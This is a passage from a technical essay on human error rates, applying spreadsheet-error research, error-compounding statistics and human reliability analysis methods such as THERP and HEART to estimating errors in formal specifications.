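People found none of the 15 errors as often as 60% of the time, and they found three of them less than 10% of the time. The tools did best on a number stored as text, which looks normal on the screen but can be detected by software from the cell's type. Their results were mixed on formulas that were legal but had the wrong meaning. They scored 55% when a formula added the wrong cell or added instead of multiplying, better than people did. But they scored only 9% when the operations were in the wrong order, an error that also occurred in some of the Lean specifications in CLEVER.

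These results don't fit Panko's rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips and lapses, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas and about 0% for errors in the overall model, including omissions. Anderson's participants found only 32% of the typing errors in the data, but they found the missing variable more often than any other error. Panko's rate for slips may be high partly because it includes those people notice as they type, while anyone inspecting the finished work sees only the slips that remain. The missing variable may have been easy to find because participants could tell from the rest of the spreadsheet that it belonged in the formula.

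The rate for lapses is also doubtful. The most common error in the first wall experiment was forgetting the second worker, which is a lapse in Reason's sense, and few people in that experiment managed to correct their own spreadsheets.

Planted errors may differ from the ones people make naturally. Aurigemma and Panko avoided this problem by using 44 income statements in which students had made 97 errors. Other students, each checking one spreadsheet, found 54 of them (56%). They found 11 of the 16 execution errors (69%) and 39 of the 81 planning errors (48%). These two counts add up to 50 rather than 54, apparently because four errors were hard to classify. The difference between the two rates is in the direction Panko's rates suggest, but with only 16 execution errors it could be due to chance.

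Two auditing tools did far worse on the same errors. Five students, who already knew where the errors were, judged whether either tool had usefully flagged them. One student reported five useful flags and the others none. Aurigemma and Panko divide the five by 970 opportunities (97 errors × five students × two tools) and get 0.5%. This understates the tools' performance, because all five students judged the same two tools. If that one student was right, the tools flagged 5 of the 97 errors, or about 5%, including three of the 16 execution errors and two of the 81 planning errors. The test also left out the maps, which had been the auditors' most productive aid in the study of 50 workbooks.

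In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), sixty students looked for eight planted errors and found 63% of them when working alone. They found omissions much less often than the other errors, according to Panko's later summary.

Working with other people from the start may reduce errors. *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?* (Panko, 1996) compared people building a spreadsheet alone with teams of two and four. The teams reduced omissions and Eureka errors the most. They had little effect on Cassandra errors, and mechanical errors tended to happen too quickly for teammates to notice. The overall improvement was moderate, but in the 2001 experiment Panko and Halverson found that groups of three made 78% fewer errors than people working alone. A second author may therefore help more with forgotten requirements than with typing errors, which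 a tool might catch anyway.

### The same kinds in a specification

Five checks are available to many specification authors:

- *Syntax and type checking* tests whether the text is legal and whether every name has a definition.
- A *satisfiability check* tests whether any behaviour at all meets the specification.
- A *vacuity check* tests whether each part of a formula makes a difference to the result.
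- *Example behaviours* are runs that the specification allows or forbids, which the author looks at and judges.
- *Comparison with the requirement* means that somebody goes through the original requirement and looks for each part of it in the specification.

The table applies them to the robot and the door.

| Kind of error | Example | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, illegal result | `always (opne implies still)` | Syntax and type checking |
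| Mechanical, legal result | `always (closed implies still)`, with "closed" typed for "open" | Example behaviours: the robot may move while the door is open |
| Logic, contradiction | `always still`, without the condition about the door, alongside `eventually (not still)` | Satisfiability check |
| Logic, condition that never holds | "Still in the hall and in the kitchen" becomes `always ((hall and kitchen) implies still)` | Vacuity check: the robot is never in both rooms |
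| Logic, wrong scope | `open implies still`, without `always` | Example behaviours: the door opens later and the robot moves |
| Lapse while reading | A limit of 5 metres where the requirement has 3 | Comparison with the requirement |
| Omission | No clause for "sound the horn before moving again" | Comparison with the requirement |

The last column is based on how the checks work, because the spreadsheet experiments didn't test the checks. The errors in the first two rows are like the spelling errors that Aurigemma and Panko use as an analogy. A spelling checker catches "theb" for "then", but it accepts "them" because it is also a word. Panko reports that human proofreaders have similar trouble, finding 85% to 95% of errors that produce a non-word but only about 70% of those that produce another word.

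The first three checks require no judgement from the author until the tool reports a problem. An example behaviour, however, exposes an error only if the author recognizes that the behaviour is wrong, and an author who has misunderstood the requirement may approve it.

A list of error types may not improve a review by itself. In an experiment described by Powell and colleagues, Purser and Chadwick asked professionals and students to look for errors in spreadsheets, then gave them a classification of errors and asked them to search again. With the classification, people found more bad practices but fewer of the errors that made a number wrong. An author could instead use the table to decide which checks to run, since a specification that has passed only the first three checks may still contain four of the table's seven errors.

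### Why a missing requirement leaves nothing to flag

Suppose two authors write specifications for the same robot. The first author's requirement is that the robot stays still while the door is open. The second author's requirement adds that the robot must sound its horn before it moves again, but the author forgets this part. Both write the same specification:

`always (open implies still)`

The formula is correct for the first author but incomplete for the second. A tool that reads only the specification gets the same text in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and any warning to the second author would be a false alarm for the first. The first three checks in the table find nothing wrong because the formula is legal, some behaviours satisfy it, and both "open" and "still" affect the result.

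Every legal formula is correct for someone who intends what it says. Even `open implies still` is correct for someone who cares only about the first state. But a safety rule that covers only the first state is unusual, so a tool could reasonably flag it for the author to confirm. The second author's formula contains nothing unusual to flag.

Some omissions leave an indirect trace. In *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010), Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a version of a company's spreadsheet and tried several auditing tools on it. The tools did reasonably well on every type of error except omissions. The omissions they did expose had left an input cell unused or broken the expected pattern of labels and formulas. A specification tool could similarly flag that the robot has a signal called `horn` that no clause mentions. This works only if somebody has already put the horn on the list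 of signals, and even then the missing clause may not be an error, because many signals don't need one.

A tool that also reads the English requirement, as the AI agents in the CLEVER audit did, can tell the two authors apart, because their requirements differ even though their specifications don't. But if the second author's English requirement also left out the horn, the tool could no longer distinguish them. Somebody who knows the building would then have to ask how people in the doorway will know that the robot is about to move.

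## From an error rate per element to the chance that the whole is correct

A specification is correct only if every clause in it is correct, so an author who gets 99% of clauses right may still be unlikely to produce a correct specification. How unlikely depends on the number of clauses and on whether the errors are independent.

### The compounding formula

Suppose each element has a probability p of being wrong, and an error in one element makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. One element is right with probability 1 − p, two are both right with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

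1 − (1 − p)^n

| Error rate per element | 10 elements | 25 elements | 100 elements | 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The expected number of errors is n × p, the number of elements times the error rate per element. When it equals one, the chance of at least one error is about 63%, whether there are 100 elements with a 1% error rate or 1,000 with a 0.1% error rate. For a 95% chance that 100 clauses are all correct, an author could get only about one clause in 2,000 wrong. That error rate is 40 to 100 times lower than the 2% to 5% that Panko gives for lines of code and formulas.

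In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko writes that many people, told that 5% of formulas are wrong, put the chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet at only 15% or 20%. Four formulas are enough to reach 19%. (His text gives the chance of an error as C^N, where C is the error rate per formula. This is a slip, and his table uses 1 − C^N, where C is the share of formulas that are right.)

### Which elements count

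In his 2016 survey, Panko applies this calculation only to cells in "cascades", chains of formulas in which each one uses the result of the one before. He does this because he is interested in whether a bottom-line value is wrong, and a formula that feeds no such value can't make one wrong. So n is the number of cells that feed bottom-line values, which may be much smaller than the number in the spreadsheet. He plots the chance of an error for 100 and for 25 such cells, and treats one chain of 100 cells the same as 25 chains of four.

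These two arrangements are equivalent only for someone who needs every result to be right. At an error rate of 2% per cell, the chance that at least one of the 25 short chains gives a wrong result is 87%, but the chance for any particular chain is only 8%. In their study of 25 workbooks, Powell and colleagues were surprised to find many that calculated hundreds or thousands of results instead of a few key ones. Such a workbook can be almost certain to contain an error even though most of its results are correct.

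For a specification, n also depends on the question. A system has to satisfy all the clauses together, so every clause counts when the question is whether the specification matches what its author meant. If the author only wants to know whether the specification lets the robot move while the door is open, the relevant elements are the door clause and the definitions of "open" and "still". A mistake in a clause about the horn doesn't matter, since an extra clause can only forbid more behaviour.

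### Copied formulas

Copies of a wrong formula are usually wrong too, so errors in formula cells are not independent. In the audit of 50 workbooks, the average error instance affected about ten cells.

Suppose a spreadsheet has ten different formulas, each filling ten cells, and its author gets 2% of formulas wrong. Every copy of a wrong formula is wrong, so the expected cell error rate is also 2%. Applying the compounding formula to the ten formulas gives an 18% chance of at least one error. Applying it to the 100 cells gives 87%, which is too high because copies of the same formula are not independent.

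Distinct formulas are therefore a better unit than cells, although researchers count them in different ways. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* gives the example of a row in which cells A5, B5 and D5 hold copies of one formula and C5 is blank. It counts two "unique formulas", because the blank cell separates D5 from the others. Panko counts "root formulas" across the whole spreadsheet, and so would count only one here.

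Counting only distinct formulas leaves out copying mistakes. Powell and colleagues attributed 14 of the 281 error instances with wrong results (5%) to careless copying and pasting, so the omission is small. In a specification, the equivalent of a distinct formula is a clause or definition that the author wrote separately. If ten clauses use one wrong definition of "open", that counts as one wrong element, and the clauses themselves may all be right.

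### Are the errors independent?

The audit can be used to test the formula, though Powell and colleagues did not use it this way and the calculations here are new. The audit found 281 error instances that produced wrong results in 50 workbooks, a mean of 5.62 per workbook. If errors occur independently and every workbook has the same expected number, the counts should roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when there are many opportunities and each has a small chance. If the mean is m, the Poisson probability of no events is e^(−m).

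For a mean of 5.62 such errors per workbook, a Poisson distribution predicts that 0.4% of workbooks have none, or fewer than one of the 50. Seven (14%) had none. If the Poisson assumptions held, the chance of seven or more would be less than one in a billion.

The study of 25 workbooks, whose builders confirmed the errors, gives a similar result. It found 117 errors, or 4.68 per workbook. At that average, the Poisson distribution predicts that 0.9% of workbooks have no errors, but nine of the 25 (36%) had none. The prediction is still too low without the consulting company whose five workbooks had no errors, because four of the other 20 workbooks also had none.

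The auditors probably missed errors in some of the workbooks they counted as clean, but this can't explain the gap if they missed the same share everywhere. The mean of 5.62 includes only the errors they found, and if the real number of errors per workbook follows a Poisson distribution, so does the number found when auditors catch a random 60% of them. Missed errors would help to explain the gap only if the auditors searched some workbooks much less thoroughly than others.

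A more likely explanation is that the workbooks had very different expected numbers of errors. They varied widely in size, and their builders and tasks also differed. In the study of 25 workbooks, one organization's five had 0, 0, 4, 22 and 44 errors. Powell and colleagues found that a workbook for scheduling a medical practice's staff was nearly perfect, while a financial firm's workbooks for calculating tax liabilities in the billions were complex and error-prone. Builders most often said that time pressure kept them from building better spreadsheets, but they also mentioned changing requirements, a lack of testing and designs that had grown without a plan.

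The compounding formula overestimates the chance of an error when p is an average over authors with different error rates. Suppose half of all authors never make an error and the other half get 10% of clauses wrong. The average error rate is 5%, for which the formula gives a 72% chance of at least one error in 25 clauses. But only the second half make errors, and each of them has a 93% chance of making at least one, so the chance for an author picked at random is 46%.

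### Allowing for differences between authors

Statisticians often handle such variation with a negative binomial distribution. It lets each workbook have its own expected number of errors, drawn from a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive quantities) with mean m. The probability that a workbook has no errors is then:

(1 + m/k)^(−k)

The number k describes how similar the workbooks are. A very large k gives almost the same answer as the Poisson distribution, and a small k means a few workbooks have most of the errors. With k = 1 and the audit's mean of 5.62, the formula gives 1/6.62, or 15%, close to the 14% observed.

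| | Audit of 50 workbooks | Study of 25 workbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean errors per workbook | 5.62 | 4.68 |
| Error-free, Poisson prediction | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Error-free, observed | 14% | 36% |
| Value of k that fits the observed share | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Since k can take any value, the good fit is weak evidence by itself. A slightly harder test is to keep k = 1 and use the audit's broad definition of error, under which the mean was 9.66. This predicts that 9% of workbooks have no errors and that the rest have a median of 7 or 8. The audit found 6% and a median of 7. This isn't independent confirmation, because the two definitions share many of the same errors, but the Poisson distribution's predictions are further off, with almost no error-free workbooks and a median of 9 or 10.

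A good fit to a negative binomial distribution also doesn't show why error counts vary. The distribution can arise when authors differ in how often they make errors, but also when one error leads to others in the same workbook. To separate these causes and remove the effect of workbook size, researchers would need to know how many distinct formulas and errors each workbook contains and who built it.

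For a specification of 100 clauses and an average error rate of 5%, the compounding formula gives a 0.6% chance that every clause is correct. With k = 1, the chance is 17%. The real figure probably lies between these, because part of the variation among the workbooks came from differences in their size, whereas the specification here is fixed at 100 clauses. The average number of errors is still five, so if more specifications are correct than the formula suggests, the incorrect ones must contain more errors than it suggests.

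### Learning the error rate from a partial check

If authors differ this much, checking part of a specification should reveal more about it than a published average does. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* proposes a method for large spreadsheets in which a reviewer starts with a belief about the error rate, based on the builder's record or the complexity of the task, and updates it as they check formulas.

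The reviewer expresses the belief as a beta distribution, a curve over possible error rates with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). This is like having already checked a + b formulas and found a of them wrong. If the reviewer then checks n more formulas and finds x of them wrong, the parameters become a + x and b + n − x.

In the paper's example, a spreadsheet has 900 formula cells, and the reviewer expects 20% of them to be wrong but isn't very sure, so a = 2 and b = 8. (The paper gives the standard deviation of this belief as 0.0146, but that is the variance, and the standard deviation is 0.12.) The reviewer checks 20 cells and finds two errors. This raises a to 4 and b to 26, and the expected error rate falls to 13%, which would mean about 117 errors in the 880 unchecked cells.

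The researchers also applied the method to three financial spreadsheets from a college, starting from an expected error rate of 5% (a = 5, b = 95) and updating it after checking each unique formula. They suggest that a firm could stop checking once it is confident enough that the error rate is acceptable, for example below 5%. In one spreadsheet, the probability that the error rate was below 5% stayed above 95% after about 100 formulas. In another, that probability was only 20% at the end, so the spreadsheet needed more testing or a rebuild.

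However, an acceptable error rate is a much weaker goal than a correct spreadsheet. Suppose a reviewer starts with the same belief and finds no errors in 100 formulas, so a = 5 and b = 195. A new calculation from these parameters gives a 97% probability that the error rate is below 5%, but only a 13% probability that the next 100 formulas are all correct. An author who needs every clause to be right can't use this stopping rule.

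The paper acknowledges other weaknesses in the method. The method assumes that reviewers notice every error in the formulas they check, and it does not account for omissions. The researchers checked formulas in order, although neighbouring formulas may share errors, and they suggest that a random selection might represent the whole spreadsheet better. They did not compare predicted with actual error rates, leaving that to later work, so the three examples illustrate the method but do not show that its predictions are accurate.

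### Working backwards from CLEVER

The audit of CLEVER found that 80 of its 161 Lean specifications were wrong, which is an error rate for whole specifications. Running the compounding formula backwards gives a rate per clause. If each specification has n independent clauses and a share s of the specifications is correct, then:

p = 1 − s^(1/n)

Here s is 81/161, or 50.3%. The last column of the table uses k = 1 to allow for differences between specifications. All these rates are new calculations, not findings of the audit.

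| Clauses per specification | Error rate per clause, all specifications alike | Error rate per clause, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | about 20% |
| 10 | 7% | about 10% |
| 20 | 3% | about 5% |

The rates range from 3% to 20%, so the same audit could support the claim that people write clauses about as accurately as lines of code, or that their error rate is several times higher. These are also the errors that remained after review. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing each other's.

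To choose among the rows, somebody would have to count the clauses in all 161 specifications, which requires a rule for what a clause is. The specification for problem 72 shows the difficulty. The program has to return "true" exactly when a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w. Thakur and colleagues print this specification as an example of one that doesn't give away the program. With Lean's symbols replaced by words, it has four parts:

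- if the result is true, the list is a palindrome
- if the result is true, the sum is at most w
- if the list is not a palindrome, the result is false
- if the sum is not at most w, the result is false

The third clause is logically equivalent to the first, and the fourth to the second, so the four clauses state only two different requirements. Both are correct, but neither ever requires the result to be true, so a program that always answers "false" passes. The missing third requirement is that the result must be true if both conditions hold. If every CLEVER specification were this short, the implied error rate per element (treating all specifications alike) would be 16% counting four elements, 20% counting three and 29% counting two.

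The number of errors in each faulty specification would also help. If errors were independent, about 20 to 23 of the 161 specifications should contain at least two. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* identified two types of error in only five, but it didn't count instances of each type, so a specification with the same mistake in two places could appear to have only one error. Other errors may have been missed because nobody kept looking after finding one that was enough to make the specification wrong.

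With both counts, one could also test whether longer specifications are wrong more often. At an error rate of 7% per clause, if errors were independent, about 30% of five-clause specifications and about 75% of 20-clause ones would be wrong. If the real difference were much smaller, the number of clauses would be a poor guide to the risk, and the difficulty of each problem might matter more.

### What the formula leaves out

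Two errors can cancel. Suppose the author defines "open" to mean that the door's sensor reads 1, but the sensor reads 1 when the door is closed. The author also mistakenly writes `always ((not open) implies still)`, so the robot stays still when the door really is open, as intended. Both mistakes count as errors when calculating the chance that the whole is correct, yet the specification allows exactly the right behaviour until a colleague corrects one of them.

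Many other errors do no harm at first. In the study of 25 workbooks, the errors that had no effect on the results were often references to a wrong cell that happened to contain the right value. Such an error can become harmful as soon as an input changes. Of the errors that did affect the results, 47 changed a result by less than 10%. If 40% of errors are harmless, as in that study, the chance of a harmful one among 100 elements at an error rate of 1% is 45% instead of 63%. But the 40% may not apply to errors in general. Powell and colleagues suggest that builders watch the key results and fix errors that affect them, which would leave a larger share of harmless errors for an auditor to find.

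The formula also goes wrong when an author repeats one misunderstanding throughout a text. Suppose a specification has 20 clauses with `until`, and there is a 30% chance that its author misunderstands the operator and gets all 20 wrong. Otherwise all 20 are right. Averaged over many such authors, 30% of the clauses are wrong. From that rate, the compounding formula gives a 99.9% chance that a specification has at least one error, but the real chance is 30%.

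Something like this may have happened in CLEVER, where two kinds of mistake, misplaced conditions and missing parentheses, account for 27 of the 80 faulty specifications. The audit sorted the errors by type, not by annotator, so it doesn't show whether a few people repeated the same mistake or many people made it once. Repeated mistakes are easier to correct in a review. If one person misunderstood `until`, a reviewer who understands it can find the problem in any of the 20 clauses and then correct them all, whereas the reviewer would have to find 20 unrelated mistakes one at a time.

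## Estimating an author's error probability with human reliability analysis

An average error rate does not reflect conditions such as a deadline, an inexperienced author or a reviewer who shares the author's misunderstandings. Safety engineers, mostly in the nuclear industry, have developed methods called *human reliability analysis* (HRA) to adjust an error rate for such conditions. These methods produce a *human error probability*, the estimated chance that a person fails at one defined task under stated conditions.

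An analyst can easily calculate an error probability for a specification author, but the result depends so heavily on judgement that two reasonable analyses of the same job can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### The common procedure

Most of the methods use the same arithmetic:

1. Divide the work into tasks, such as translating one requirement.
2. Give each task a nominal error probability, meaning its probability under ordinary conditions.
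3. Multiply this by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely, such as stress.
4. Multiply the result by the probability that a later check misses the error.

This gives the probability that an error remains in one task, and summing these probabilities over all tasks gives the expected number of residual errors.

Bell and Swain (1983) divide human reliability analysis into twelve steps in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*. The analyst visits the plant, walks or talks through the plant's procedures and breaks them into individual actions before assigning any probability. Near the end, the analyst tests how much the result changes under different assumptions (a sensitivity analysis). They wrote the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and expected a specialist in human performance to carry it out, repeating steps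 as new information arrives.

### THERP

Their procedure follows the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst looks up a nominal probability for the task and multiplies it by a factor for stress and experience. Panko reprints most of these factors:

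| Stress | Type of task | Skilled worker | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Either | 2 | 2 |
| Optimum | Step-by-step | 1 | 1 |
| Optimum | Dynamic | 1 | 2 |
| Moderately high | Step-by-step | 2 | 4 |
| Moderately high | Dynamic | 5 | 10 |

A step-by-step task follows a formal procedure. A dynamic task requires diagnosis, decisions or keeping track of several things at once, so translating a requirement into logic is probably dynamic. A novice is someone who has done the task for less than six months. In this table, novices make at most twice as many errors as skilled workers, which is about the difference the spreadsheet experiments suggest.

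THERP also allows for *dependence*, which in a check means that the checker is more likely to miss an error because of whatever led the author to make it. Suppose the checker would miss a share N of errors when working independently. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation for the share that the checker actually misses:

| Dependence | Share missed | If N is 1% | If N is 40% |
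|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 40% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 43% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 49% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 70% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

All five equations have the form d + (1 − d) × N, where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The checker is certain to repeat the author's error in a share d of cases, and in the rest works independently, with error probability N. Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for these values of d and recommended revising them once better data existed, but analysts have kept using them unchanged.

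Dependence raises the miss rate proportionally more for good checkers. High dependence makes a checker who would otherwise miss 1% of errors about 50 times as likely to miss one, but it less than doubles the miss rate of a checker who would otherwise miss 40%.

### HEART

Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985 as a quicker method that would work in any industry. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016; a different Bell) describes how it works. The analyst chooses the best fit from nine generic task types, each with a nominal error probability. The original values range from 55% for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed to 0.002% for responding to a system with automated supervision.

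The analyst then looks through a list of 38 error-producing conditions for any that apply. Each has a multiplier, which is the most that it is expected to raise the error probability. The multiplier is 17 for an unfamiliar situation, 11 for a shortage of time and about 1.2 for ill health. Since a condition is rarely present in full, the analyst also judges what proportion of the maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1. If m is the multiplier and p the proportion, the formula is:

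error probability = nominal probability × [(m₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × ...

A mild shortage of time, with p = 0.2, gives a factor of (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3.

Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers, abstracts and websites to check the multipliers. Only 180 papers met their standards, which included at least ten participants per condition and usable counts of errors. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, but for some of these they found no new evidence. They raised the multiplier for emotional stress from 1.3 to 2 and the one for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. Some of the evidence has little to do with engineering. For unnecessary extra team members, the only recent study they found was of driving tests, which candidates failed 1.29 times as often when another person was in the car.

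### Twenty requirements and a deadline

Suppose an engineer has to translate 20 written requirements into temporal logic under time pressure, and a colleague then checks the formulas. In HEART, a "complex task requiring high level of comprehension and skill" has a nominal error probability of 16%. If the analyst puts the time pressure at 20% of its maximum effect, the nominal probability is multiplied by 3, which gives 48% for each requirement. The expected number of wrong formulas before the check is 20 × 0.48 = 9.6.

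Participants in the spreadsheet inspection experiments missed about 40% of errors, so 40% is a reasonable starting value for the share the colleague would miss. An independent check would leave 9.6 × 0.4 = 3.8 errors. For a highly dependent check, THERP's equation raises the share missed to 70%, which leaves 6.7 errors.

Another analyst might classify the same job differently. If the engineer writes temporal logic every day, it could count as a "routine, highly practised" task, with a nominal probability of 2%. A third analyst might choose HEART's "fairly simple task performed rapidly", at 9%. A fourth might use THERP. Its tables cover plant operation, so this analyst might borrow a nominal probability of 2% from the bottom of Panko's range for a line of code. The analyst would then multiply it by 5 for a skilled person doing a dynamic task under moderately high stress, or by 2 if the engineer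 works step by step from a written procedure.

| Classification | Error probability per requirement | Errors before the check | After an independent check | After a highly dependent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEART, complex | 48% | 9.6 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| HEART, fairly simple but rapid | 27% | 5.4 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| HEART, routine | 6% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Borrowed 2%, THERP dynamic | 10% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
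| Borrowed 2%, THERP step-by-step | 4% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The level of dependence changes the estimate by a factor of 1.75, while the classification changes it by a factor of 12. If errors in different requirements are independent, the chance that all 20 formulas are correct after an independent check is 62% for the routine classification and about 1% for the complex one. An engineer who classifies the task as routine might therefore reasonably hope to be finished, while one who classifies it as complex should plan for another round of review.

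Analysts can also disagree about the proportion. At half the maximum time pressure, the factor is 6 and the error probability for the complex task is 96%. At the full multiplier of 11, it would be 176%, so an analyst has to cap the result at 100%. The nominal probability for the "rapid" classification already assumes that the person is hurrying, so adding a factor for time pressure may count the same condition twice.

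Applying THERP's dependence equation to the miss rate from an inspection experiment can count some dependence twice. Such an experiment measures how many existing errors people miss. If similar people made those errors naturally, the result already includes some dependence, because authors and inspectors may share the same misunderstandings. The equation is more useful for a checker whose situation differs from the experiment's, such as a colleague who learned temporal logic from the author.

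Authors who check their own work are an extreme case. In Panko's 1996 wall experiment, 84% of the students with wrong spreadsheets failed to correct them. If an independent checker would miss 40%, THERP gives a miss rate of 70% for high dependence and 100% for complete dependence, so the students' 84% lies between the two. The 40% comes from other experiments with other spreadsheets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that THERP's upper dependence levels are realistic for self-checking.

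A colleague could stay more independent by writing their own formulas from the English before looking at the author's, then using a tool to test whether the two versions are equivalent. The CLEVER audit found that such a test misses errors that both versions share.

### Forecasting the defects that programmers will make

Some software researchers have used the psychology behind these methods to predict which mistakes people will make, without estimating how likely each one is. In *HEDF*, Huang and Strigini (2023) tested whether someone could forecast the defects in a program from its written requirements alone. They report finding no earlier method that used theories of human error to do this.

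The method gives an analyst a short list of error patterns from psychology and the situations that tend to trigger them. One is the post-completion error, in which a person forgets a last step, such as taking the original off the photocopier, because they have already achieved the main goal. Another is applying a familiar rule to a case that is an exception. The analyst reads the requirements, looks for places that fit a pattern and writes down the defect they expect there.

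The test used a task from a programming contest, in which 55 computer science undergraduates had written programs to draw the Chinese character *jiong* at different levels of nesting. An independent engineer inspected every version they submitted and found 22 forms of defect, with 70 occurrences when each form is counted once per student who made it. Four analysts then tried to predict the defects without seeing any code. They first relied on their own experience, with no time limit, and then had 75 minutes of training in the method and 45 minutes to apply it.

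In the first round, a professor with 20 years of consulting experience in software quality forecast three of the defects that occurred. The other three analysts forecast none. With the method, each of the four forecast between three and six. On average, 79% of the defects an analyst forecast with the method had occurred in at least one program.

Huang and Strigini report that the method forecast 75.7% of the defects, or 53 of 70 occurrences. However, this figure pools the forecasts of all four analysts and counts a defect every time it occurs. Together, the analysts forecast only 7 of the 22 forms of defect, and one of those, a missing blank line after the drawing, accounts for 23 occurrences. Without it, the share falls to 30 of 47, or 64%. A single analyst forecast 43.6% of the occurrences on average, with a range of 10% to 65.7%. The lowest-scoring analyst forecast only seven occurrences,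 and so must have missed the blank line.

The design may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. Every analyst used it in the second round, after thinking about the problem in the first, and no comparison group made a second attempt without it. Huang had analysed the same task before and trained the analysts herself, although she gave them no examples from it. The results come from one small program, so they show that such forecasts are possible, but not how well they would work elsewhere.

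A single nominal probability for "translate a requirement" in THERP or HEART would also hide large differences in how likely particular mistakes are. Of the 55 students, 23 (42%) forgot the blank line, but 13 of the 22 defect forms each occurred in only one student's work (2%). Forgetting the blank line was therefore over 20 times as common as any of those 13 defects, even though the students did the same task under the same conditions.

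A specification author could use the forecasting method without any probabilities. In "Stay still while the door is open, and sound the horn before moving again", the last part is easy to forget once the main rule is written, so a reviewer could mark it for a second look. Work on requirements has gone in a similar direction. Huang and Strigini mention a study in which students who had learned a classification of human errors wrote requirements with fewer defects. *Human Factors in Software Reliability Engineering* (2015) proposes making human error analysis a regular part of software development, including work on requirements documents. These approaches help recognize and prevent errors, whereas THERP and HEART would need a probability for each error.

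The arithmetic also leaves out defects caused by more than one human error, because it treats every residual error as one slip by the author that one check then missed. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), which traced defects at a software company back to human errors, found that a small number had more than one, often from different stages of development. In a specification, for example, a manager might write an ambiguous requirement and the engineer might then choose the wrong reading. An estimate of the engineer's error probability that assumes clear requirements would be too low.

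### How far to trust the numbers

According to Bell and Swain, most of the probabilities in Swain and Guttmann's handbook are also extrapolations, from tasks outside nuclear plants that call for similar behaviour. Using them in a new field is therefore acceptable in principle, as long as the tasks are alike. But most of the values are for people following rules, and Bell and Swain write that there was "relatively little information" on errors of interpretation or decision-making. An author who misunderstands `until` or chooses the wrong reading of a sentence makes this kind of error.

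*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course by Kelly and Boring (2009), includes an exercise that shows the kind of work THERP was designed for. Coolant is leaking from a reactor, and the operators have to close two valves. A supervisor reads out the emergency procedure and an operator carries it out, with moderate dependence between them. The procedure defines the right action, so an analyst can list the ways of getting it wrong. By contrast, most of the work of translating a requirement is deciding which formula is right.

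The same course includes the worksheet for SPAR-H, a simpler method for nuclear plants. For diagnosis, SPAR-H multiplies the error probability by 10 for people with little experience or training and by 0.5 for those with a lot, a ratio of 20 to 1, while the ratio in the THERP table is never more than 2 to 1. SPAR-H also multiplies by 10 if there is barely enough time, and by 0.01 if people have more than twice the time they need and over half an hour to spare. Extra time may help that much in a control room, where the instruments keep supplying new evidence about the fault, but an author who wrongly believes that `x until y` doesn't require y to happen will probably still believe it after another week.

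Studies that compare the methods' predictions with real performance give some support for using them in their original setting. Bell and Williams cite several, including an international project that used data from a control-room simulator. They conclude that HEART's estimates "broadly correlate with known data" and give similar insights to more complicated methods. Williams invented HEART, so this is not an independent judgement. A correlation is also weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because estimates that were all ten times too high would correlate just as well. It would show that an analyst can tell which tasks are riskier, but not that they can predict how many errors a specification will contain.

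Agreement between analysts matters as much as accuracy, since an author will usually have only one analysis. Huang and Strigini's four analysts had the same training, materials and task, but their coverage of the defects differed by a factor of more than six. Their expertise also varied widely, and they were naming defects instead of estimating probabilities, so other analysts might agree more closely on a HEART estimate. For THERP, Bell and Swain warn that even deciding whether a plant's conditions count as normal is "highly subjective". The handbook's uncertainty ranges also come from judgement and are not statistical confidence limits.

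Regulators have raised similar concerns. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) criticizes companies for putting precise probabilities of human failure into risk assessments without documenting their assumptions or data. The NRC has said that many conventional HRA methods lack data on newer technology such as digital control systems, and it has collected results from a wider range of studies for a replacement method.

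Bell and Swain tell analysts to replace the handbook's data on human performance with better data wherever they can find it. For temporal logic, the best available data are the survey results, in which researchers got 28% of formulas wrong. For 20 requirements, that rate gives 5.6 errors before the check, almost the same as the figure in HEART's "fairly simple but rapid" row. The match is a coincidence, because the survey's sentences were unusually tricky and the HEART figure includes a factor for time pressure.

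## Which error rates carry over to formal specifications

The result of a human reliability analysis depends heavily on the probability the analyst picks at the start. A simpler approach is to multiply the number of elements in a specification by an error rate measured on code or spreadsheets. For an early draft of one large specification, for the seL4 operating system kernel, a rate of 2% to 5% per line gives about the right number of errors. The same rate is far too low for tricky temporal logic formulas, and it can't be used to predict which errors will survive a proof or how much harm they will do.

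### What counts as one element

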